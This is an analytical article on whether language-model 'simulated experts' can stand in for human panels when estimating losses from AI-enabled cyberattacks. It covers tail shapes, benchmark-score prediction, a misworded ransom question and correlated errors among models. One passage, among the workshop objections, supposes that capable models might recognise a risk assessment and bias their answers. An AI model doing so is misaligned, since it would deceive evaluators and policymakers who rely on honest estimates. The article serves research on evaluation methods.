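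For rare losses, the most important difference between the human and simulated panels is in the tail. Murray and colleagues subtracted the median from each distribution of total losses and divided by the width of its middle half, which leaves only the shape. The human panel's tail became heavier at each higher level of AI capability, but the simulated panel's tail showed no such pattern. In dollars, the simulated distributions spread out as capability rose in almost all nine scenarios, but this would also happen if every loss became ten times larger. The humans' answers imply that the worst outcomes grow faster than the typical ones. They may be wrong, but a regulator who had only the simulated panel would miss this possibility.

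Ranges that are too narrow can make AI appear to reduce harm. In two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the best state hackers, the expected loss fell when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might slow down or mislead such attackers, and partly because they often replaced a wide, skewed baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. For example, a baseline PERT curve for damage per attack that runs from zero to $10 million and peaks at $1 million has a mean of $2.3 million. If a simulated expert raises the peak to $1.2 million but narrows the range to between $800,000 and $1.6 million, the mean falls to $1.2 million. AI then seems to nearly halve the damage, even though the best guess has risen by 20%.

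### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts by having them estimate AI systems' withheld benchmark scores, as described earlier. Their paper, released in February 2026 and since revised, now covers Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (a set of about 1,500 real software flaws). With GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, estimated and actual scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. The estimates were typically off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average.

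The models had not simply memorised the scores. Their errors on Cybench were about three to four times larger when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the briefing. But the models relied heavily on what they knew about particular AI systems. With the names of the systems and the benchmark hidden, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym.

A high correlation can also come from easy distinctions. On BountyBench, AI systems repair up to 90% of the flaws but detect at most 12.5%, so predicting from the type of task alone gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the simulated experts' correlation averaged 0.71.

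The models' ranges did worse than their best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. The prompts asked for plausible ranges without fixing a confidence level, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals, which would include using the upper end as a 95th percentile.

### Why this does not validate estimates of rare losses

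An error of five percentage points matters little when the true success rate is 50%. But if the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, an estimate of 5.1% makes the expected harm 51 times its true value. Correlation can also be high when estimated losses are far from the true ones. It would be a perfect 1 even if every estimate were half the true loss.

Most of the benchmark questions also required the model only to place a system among similar ones. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the withheld system had scored higher than every system in the briefing. Estimates of harm from future AI always go beyond anything on record in this way.

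The ransomware answers show how little the benchmark test settles. These are the second-round medians for AI that can solve the hardest task:

| | Gangs | Attempts per gang per year | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two models predicted benchmark scores about equally well, so we can't use that accuracy to decide which to believe about ransomware, where their answers imply numbers of attacks that differ by a factor of 19. An analyst also can't correct for a known bias, because SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower quantities than the humans, while those running on Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones.

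Agreement with human experts is not a reliable test either, because different simulations can match different groups of experts. The two human groups in the March 2025 study disagreed. SaferAI's early simulated experts matched the more sceptical group, while GPT-5.1, in Lorenz and Fritz's version of the same study, came within 5 points of the other.

### What the ransom question exposed

Written reasons can show that an expert answered a different question from the one asked. In the earlier ransom example, four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the $550,000 payment by the chance that a victim pays, so they started from $165,000.

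The question's wording was at fault. Lorenz and Fritz explain that it asked for the average ransom over all successful attacks, which would include attacks where the victim pays nothing. $165,000 is a reasonable answer to the question as literally worded. The human panel used $550,000 throughout, probably because the sheet gave that figure.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the written reasons and in the reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. With Opus 4.1, the multiplication appeared only in the traces. Its written reasons mentioned things like "modest increases", so organisers who kept only the written reasons would have missed the mistake.

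They then reran the question, stating that the amount was conditional on payment. All ten simulated experts now started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's median stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the hardest level. The new wording removed the misreading, but Opus 4.1 and the human experts still had a real difference about how much AI would help. Repeating such a question with people would mean reconvening the panel, whose members would remember their first answers.

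The misreading may also affect SaferAI's comparison. An answer of $165,000 is 70% below $550,000, and 70% is also the largest gap Murray and colleagues report between simulated and human quantities. The match could be a coincidence, but it is worth checking before concluding that language models are more cautious than people.

The reasons models give for their estimates don't always explain why the estimates differ. For the number of gangs, both models cited the same limits on growth equally often, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but one estimated 27 and the other 175. Their reasons listed factors but not how the models turned them into a number.

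### Five descriptions of one model

Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence when they all run on the same model. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the ransomware study, first-round answers differed by 2.4 percentage points when the model was the same but the expert descriptions differed, and by 4.8 points when the description was the same but the models differed. After feedback, the gap between descriptions shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. A panel can therefore agree almost unanimously on a number that depends mainly on which model the researchers chose.

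The descriptions seem to matter little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the March 2025 study with five identical superforecasters, the average answers changed by only 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. The simulated experts also referred to the panel's average or feedback in about half of their written reasons, compared with 0.6% for the humans. There is normally no feedback to cite in the first round, so almost all of their second-round reasons probably mentioned it.

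*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured how often one model makes the same mistakes when it checks facts under different role descriptions. The correlations between errors were 0.52 for a sceptic and an advocate, 0.65 for the sceptic and a subject expert, and 0.86 for the advocate and the subject expert. By the formula for the effective number of experts, the three roles are equivalent to about 1.3 independent experts. On two of the harder sets of questions, the correlation between the sceptic and the advocate fell below 0.4, so telling a model to look for objections may add more variety than giving it another job title.

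Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten models judging other systems' answers provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges, and the panel did hardly any better than its best member.

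Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But using models from different developers doesn't guarantee more varied errors. In a small experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

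All five studies used tasks where the researchers could identify mistakes. The correlations may be different for ransomware losses, where nobody can measure them. A large gap between models is still a useful warning, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel.

### Replacing experts or helping them

Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were interested in simulated experts mainly because human experts are scarce and expensive to question. Murray and colleagues add that a model only has to match human forecasters to be useful, since it can answer thousands of questions that no human panel has time for.

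That argument depends on knowing that the model matches the experts. The direct comparison covers one ransomware scenario, in which the model's estimates of quantities did not match the experts'. SaferAI's scenarios about power grids and state espionage have no human estimates of AI's effect to compare with the model's.

Some participants objected that there has been too little testing. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model's answers reflect its training data, and cite research in which models favoured well-documented situations and different models gave inconsistent answers. Favouring well-documented situations is a particular problem for estimating rare harms, which are poorly documented almost by definition.

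Another objection is that the method is circular, because the systems estimating the danger are of the same kind as those posing it. If models share a blind spot about what AI can do, a simulated panel will have it too. Jackson and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable models could recognise a risk assessment and bias their answers. Policymakers are used to relying on human experts, so they might give little weight even to accurate estimates.

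The workshop report favours combining language models with human experts. One tool, AutoElicit, has a language model draft a probability distribution, which experts can then improve by adding what they know in ordinary words. Its developers tested it on structured problems such as medical classification, where data is available to check the result. Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing parts of a risk model with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers, which would test both simulated and human estimates.

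For a panel on AI losses, the safest use is to test the questions on several models before any human sees them. This would probably have caught the ambiguous ransom question for a few dollars. If simulated probabilities continue to match human ones in other scenarios, organisers could ask people only about the three quantities, which would cut each expert's work from 50 estimates per round to 15. The experts should give their first answers before they see the simulated ones, which could otherwise become another anchor.
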